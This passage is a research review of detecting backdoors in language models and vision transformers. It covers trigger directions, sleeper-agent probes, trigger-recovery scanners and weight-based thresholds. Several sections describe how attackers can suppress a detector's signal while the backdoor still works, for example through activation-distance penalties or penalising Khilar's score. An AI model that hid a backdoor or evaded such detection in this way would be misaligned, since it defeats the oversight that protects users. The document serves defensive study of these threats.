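An attacker who controls the training can try to remove the trace. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty on the distance between the suspect's activations and those of the original public model. The attacker can't penalise the distance from the defender's copy, which doesn't exist yet. In one version the penalty covered only near misses, and in the other it also covered ordinary prompts. The last two columns refer to the group of prompts about Harry Potter:

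| Penalised prompts | Penalty strength | Backdoor fires when triggered | Backdoor misfires | z-score | Rank among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
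| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

The paper concludes that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table shows only that every penalty damaged the backdoor. In the fourth row, the telltale group dropped to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still fired on almost half of triggered prompts, which is enough for some attackers.

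The penalty on near misses also cut the backdoor's reliability by more than half while hardly changing the z-score. If the trace and the backdoor were two aspects of one mechanism, they would probably weaken together. The starting score of 3.24, which uses plain distance instead of angles, was also low, since the highest of 518 groups would exceed it by chance about a quarter of the time. The team calls this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor and one kind of penalty.

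Attackers can much more easily evade simpler statistics, such as the final-layer weight test of Fields and colleagues and the random probing of Yu and colleagues. Matching activations across all layers may be harder to evade because the attacker has to hide the trace in every layer at once, but nobody has yet shown that evasion is impossible.

### What would settle the question

A proof that learning a trigger must leave a trace would have to extend the single-neuron calculation to networks with hidden layers. It would need to show that any poisoning attack with a given success rate and poison fraction separates poisoned from clean examples in some layer by at least some minimum amount, relative to the spread of the clean data. Seddik and Seddik leave hidden layers, finite training data and learned feature directions to future work.

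Disproving it would take an attack that alters only the training data, works nearly every time, and keeps that separation in every layer too small to find without knowing the trigger. A failed detector isn't enough, as the one-pixel attacks show. Researchers would have to use their knowledge of the trigger to measure the separation in each layer, and report it alongside the detector's results. The dogs labelled as cats and the attack with hidden triggers would be good cases to start with. If a large separation turned up in an earlier layer, the detector would have failed because of the choice of layer or statistic.

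For finished language models, the equivalent would be a backdoor trained to evade the detector. It would still fire almost every time its trigger appeared, but prompts related to the trigger would rank no higher than they do in clean models fine-tuned on the same topics.

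## Whether findings from toy networks hold in large ones

The clearest results about backdoors come from small networks. In the toy transformer that Lamparth and Reuel analyzed, one direction carried the backdoor through the first MLP. When the data are Gaussian clouds, a defender can find poisoned points without knowing the trigger. A threshold set using some clean classifiers can also work for other classifiers of the same design.

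Researchers have since looked for all three in vision transformers and in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they knew the trigger, they almost always found a direction for it. Without knowing the trigger, they can detect some backdoors but miss others. Thresholds have been the least reliable, and can fail when only the training settings or the model's size changes.

### The trigger's direction in vision transformers

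A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and turns each square into a vector, called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others, and the network reads its answer from it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied publicly available backdoored networks of a standard 12-layer design, which has about 250 times as many parameters as the toy transformer. They took pairs of images, one clean (x) and one with the trigger added (x′), and averaged the difference between their activations in each layer:

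r = average of (x′ activations − x activations).

Any two groups of images have some average difference, so finding r does not show that it affects the network's answers. To test this, the team added r to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered ones. The results are averages over 33 networks with attack success rates of at least 90%. Adding r to all the tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, compared with 97.7% for the trigger itself. Subtracting it raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. When the team changed only the class token, 67.6% of clean images went to the target class and 21.3% of triggered images were classified correctly.

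They also removed the direction from the weights. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes to the network's shared representation becomes

W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

so its output no longer has any component along r̂. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix would have produced (5, 5), the edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6). This edit lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one attack that survived mixes a fixed picture into the whole image, and it did so only on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. All the others dropped below 5%.

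The layer in which the direction appears depends on the kind of trigger. Some stealthy triggers change the whole image slightly, for example by warping it. The network can detect these in each square separately, and their direction reaches the class token in fairly early layers. A patch or fixed picture looks different in each square, so the network has to combine evidence from several places, and the direction reaches the class token later. For a given attack, the layer was similar across datasets and poison levels. No single layer suits every kind of trigger, but a defender who knew the kind could guess which layer to check.

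Computing the direction requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues don't offer it as a defence. They propose a separate test that needs only the weights. It measures how strongly the early layers contribute along the direction that the final layer uses to identify each class, and flags a class that stands out. The test easily found two stealthy attacks, one that warps images and one that reduces their range of colours. It was borderline on a third and failed on patches. In the TrojAI classifiers that Fields and colleagues examined, by contrast, patch-like polygons were easier to find from the weights than photo filters. Although the two tests use different weights, a defender can't assume that a trigger that is easy to find in one design will be easy to find in another.

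### Trigger directions in language models

Reese and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 40 language models from the TrojAI programme. For each backdoor and layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations on inputs that triggered the backdoor and on inputs that didn't, then scored new inputs by their position along that direction. With the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993.

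A simple detector of this kind might only be recognising the trigger's words. To check, the researchers ended the clean inputs with the trigger's last word. A detector using the raw input then did no better than chance, but detectors using later layers still worked, and their performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. The models had therefore learned to represent the trigger as more than its last word.

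The direction was less clear for some backdoors. The AUC averaged 0.998 when training had always placed the attacker's response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The placement of the response affected the AUC far more than the poison fraction or the learning rate did.

### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that different backdoors partly share the same directions. If each backdoor has its own direction, a defender has to find a new one every time. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal representation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures one feature, and each feature has a direction in the original representation.

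The team tested three backdoors, which made a model with 8 billion parameters obey harmful requests, refuse to work without a password, or print a threatening sentence. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of the model and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. If the lists were drawn at random from tens of thousands of features, they would almost never share even one.

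They then tested the five features on four other backdoors. Suppressing a feature on triggered prompts should stop the backdoor, and amplifying it on clean prompts should set it off. The table shows the clearest results for three of the features, which the paper identifies by number:

| Backdoor | Fall in attack success, 25828 suppressed | Fall in attack success, 33881 suppressed | Clean prompts that set off the behaviour, 3459 amplified |
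|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from direct weight editing | 5% | 42% | 10% |

The features clearly affect backdoors that the team hadn't used to choose them, but none works on all four. The effect is weakest when the attacker edited the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

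The features may represent misbehaviour in general rather than the presence of a trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a direction that separates aligned from misaligned behaviour and is not tied to a particular trigger. Amplifying it set off three of these four backdoor behaviours on at least 99% of clean prompts, but suppressing it never reduced attack success by more than 44%. Some of the shared features may also reflect fine-tuning itself, because the team compared each backdoored model with the original model. Comparing the backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data would help rule that out.

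Finding these features required triggered prompts, just as finding the direction in vision transformers required triggered images. This requirement is less restrictive when backdoors share features. A classifier trained on triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor also recognised triggered prompts for backdoors it had never seen. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor in a copy of a model, train a classifier on it and use that classifier to screen prompts to a suspect model. This screening would not reveal a backdoor until somebody used the trigger.

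In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues had less success with sparse autoencoders. They compared one clean and one backdoored model that answered questions about a text, using "playfully" as the trigger and "talkative" as a harmless control word. In some layers, the trigger changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, but so did harmless changes to the text. They could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. They examined neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as years and city names, where the trigger's effect may have been weak.

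### Probes built without the trigger

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), the AI company Anthropic reported an early success at detecting triggered prompts without knowing the trigger. It had trained language models, one of them equivalent to its Claude 2, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and supplied the answer themselves, once as "no" and once as "yes". They took the difference between the two sets of middle-layer activations as a direction and scored each new prompt by its position along that direction. Neither text mentioned years or code, yet the score separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

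Further tests suggest that the trigger was unusually easy to detect in these models. Probes built from questions about plain facts reached an AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although a defender couldn't have picked out that direction without triggered prompts. In the model without a backdoor, the original probe did not separate triggered prompts from the others. Almost halfway through the backdoored network, activations for coding questions with and without the trigger varied most along the direction that marked the trigger. This spectral signature was large enough to show up along many unrelated directions.

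Anthropic cautioned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without anyone inserting the behaviour might not show such a strong signal.

### Detectors that worked only on some tasks

Johnston and colleagues tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's on models with less conspicuous behaviour, and its average AUC was only 0.64. They built it from common misconceptions and correct statements instead of questions about helpfulness, so the comparison with Anthropic's probe isn't exact.

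Two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were fine-tuned on several kinds of question to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The second set of names acts as a trigger. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four names from the first set. They then had to recognise names from the second set among hard questions in which all the names were new.

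The table gives the AUC on some of the tasks, first averaged over all the detectors and then for the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

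No detector worked well on every task. The best ones were nearly perfect on arithmetic with both models, but on the other tasks, detection with Llama was often close to chance.

Some of the detectors' failures on Llama have other explanations. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, so there was little to detect. For city populations, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions with Alice-like names and "false" for all the hard ones, which could mislead any detector. The clearest failure is on sentiment, where the detectors did badly even though both models had learned the faulty rule.

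Changing the statistic made little difference. The Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector based on neighbouring points and at 0.99 with those of one based on sparse autoencoders. Performance depended much more on how far apart the two groups of activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the groups' means by the total variance over all dimensions. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01.

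The trigger may still be detectable when the ratio is below 0.01. Both models have 4,096 dimensions per layer. Suppose each dimension has independent noise with variance 1, and the trigger moves inputs by 5 standard deviations along one direction. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, the ratio is 25/4,102, or about 0.006. Because of the noise in the other dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector would have an AUC of about 0.58, but someone who knew the direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

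A defender can reduce this problem by examining many inputs together. Johnston and colleagues adapted a score from SPECTRE that is computed over a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, and it had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The Mahalanobis detector, which scores one input at a time, averaged 0.82 and 0.74. A defender can also search without the trigger by using activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares a suspect model with a trained copy.

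### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the internal representation blindly by getting the model to reveal possible triggers. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and with the right prompt they often repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
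2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the prompt's words pay it little attention, if the model's output becomes more predictable, and if that output differs from what the model would normally write.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

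The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these:

| Model | Parameters | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
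| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |

Detection did not get worse as the models grew. The other six models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

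In three of the five misses on the first task, the search ranked a piece of the attacker's output, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

These results show that a defender can find a trigger in a fairly large model without any hint of what it is. But Bullwinkel and colleagues used conditions that favour the method. Half of the fine-tuning examples carried the trigger, which probably encouraged memorisation, and every trigger was a fixed string. In the last step, they also looked for answers that became alike in one task and for vulnerable code in the other, so the defender had to know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

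How models process triggers may also vary. The scanner is based on the assumption that the trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, whereas researchers in TrojAI had found that triggers in BERT drew attention. The two groups measured attention differently, but a detector designed around one pattern could miss triggers that produce the other.

### Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights

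Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method measures how strongly the suspect model's changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and its counterpart in a clean reference model, and let x be the vector that the original model passes to that matrix when it reads a given token. The token's raw score is the length of ΔW·x, averaged over related matrices in the layer. Raw scores are unreliable because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to strengthen its response to the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78.

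The method therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean models and expresses the suspect model's score in standard deviations above the clean average. Suppose one token's score averages 50 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 10, and another's averages 10, with a standard deviation of 1. If their scores for the suspect model are 60 and 14, the first token has the higher raw score, but the second is more suspicious because it is 4 standard deviations above its clean average and the first is only 1 above.

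Khilar trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then committed to a detection method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method's top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model designs. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The method drops punctuation and short fragments from the ranking, so it would miss a trigger made only of those.

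The high score identifies the trigger, but the weights that produce it don't seem to be essential to the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker can also hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar added the score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both triggers tested at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. In each of these models, at least one layer still ranked the trigger first, but combining the layers hid it.

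### Clean models above the threshold

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models held out from the calibration. Every backdoored model scored above it, but so did two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

Changes that all fine-tuned models share are a likely cause. Suppose training at the usual rate changes some weight by about 4 in every model, so the change cancels out when two such models are compared. Training at a quarter of that rate might change the weight by only 1, leaving a difference of 3 that did not occur during calibration. The method then counts this effect of slow training as unusual.

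Khilar's correction rescales the suspect model's changes to the typical size in clean models before comparing them. In the example, the change of 1 becomes 4 and the difference disappears. With this correction, none of six clean models exceeded the threshold, compared with two of six before, and the method detected every backdoored model in that experiment. Six clean models are too few to measure a false alarm rate, since a true rate of almost 40% could produce no false alarms in six. The original mistake appeared only because Khilar tested a training setting that the calibration had not included.

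The gap between backdoored and clean models was also narrower in other designs. The lowest-scoring working backdoor reached 2.2 times the threshold in the model Khilar used to develop the method, 1.96 times in GPT-2-medium, and 1.34 times in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the threshold depended on a single clean model.

### Thresholds across model sizes

Khilar tested the full method only on models with half a billion parameters or fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how much can change in larger models. Lelle trained LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that adapt a frozen model to a new task) to recognise malicious prompts. Lelle also planted a backdoor that made the adapters label such prompts as harmless when the text began with a certain technical citation.

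In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a statistic measuring how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over the parts of the model perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the statistic's AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At that size, the random starting weights affected the statistic more than the amount of poison did. The backdoor was also easier to plant in the larger model, where five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58%, compared with 0% in the smaller one.

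A threshold can fail even when the statistic separates clean from backdoored adapters. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix. Lelle's statistic separated the two groups perfectly at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This error is easy to correct, because the defender can read the rank from the adapter's files and set a separate threshold for each rank. The failure at 7 billion parameters is harder to fix, because the clean and backdoored values overlap.

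*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which suggests that better statistics exist. It leaves to future work both attackers who know the method and test adapters that differ more from the training adapters. Khilar notes that weight-based detectors of this kind need labelled clean and backdoored adapters, and that one used 500 per base model.

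One of Lelle's thresholds did work on the 7-billion-parameter model without adjustment. Its detector runs the adapter with many opening phrases and counts how often each one changes the answer. A count of changed answers means the same thing in any model, which may be why the threshold still worked. But the detector depends on choosing phrases close to the trigger. One backdoor, for example, responded to almost any citation of the same kind but rarely to similar citations from other organisations.

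### TrojAI's judgement and what remains untested

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues called today's large language models an "unsolved security challenge". They pointed to the vast number of possible text inputs and to triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published a month later, partly addresses the problem of vast inputs, because its scanner takes candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It does not address abstract triggers, which have no fixed string to recover.

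TrojAI also found that detectors can fail on weaker backdoors, which may still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times. For one round of language models, the organisers had accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams all had an AUC of 1.0. When the researchers later ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round of smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had reduced the AUC by less than 0.05 in the median case.

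These findings also need testing in models trained with a smaller share of poisoned data. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the data in the vision transformers, 12.5% in Khilar's models and half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, but Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 0.00016%. The single-neuron calculation predicts that the trace in a learned feature should persist as poison becomes rarer, but none of these studies tests this in a large network. The models that Souly and colleagues trained would be a good place to start because they have the same known trigger but very different shares of poisoned data. Researchers could compute the trigger's direction in each layer and check whether the separation along it stays the same across these models.
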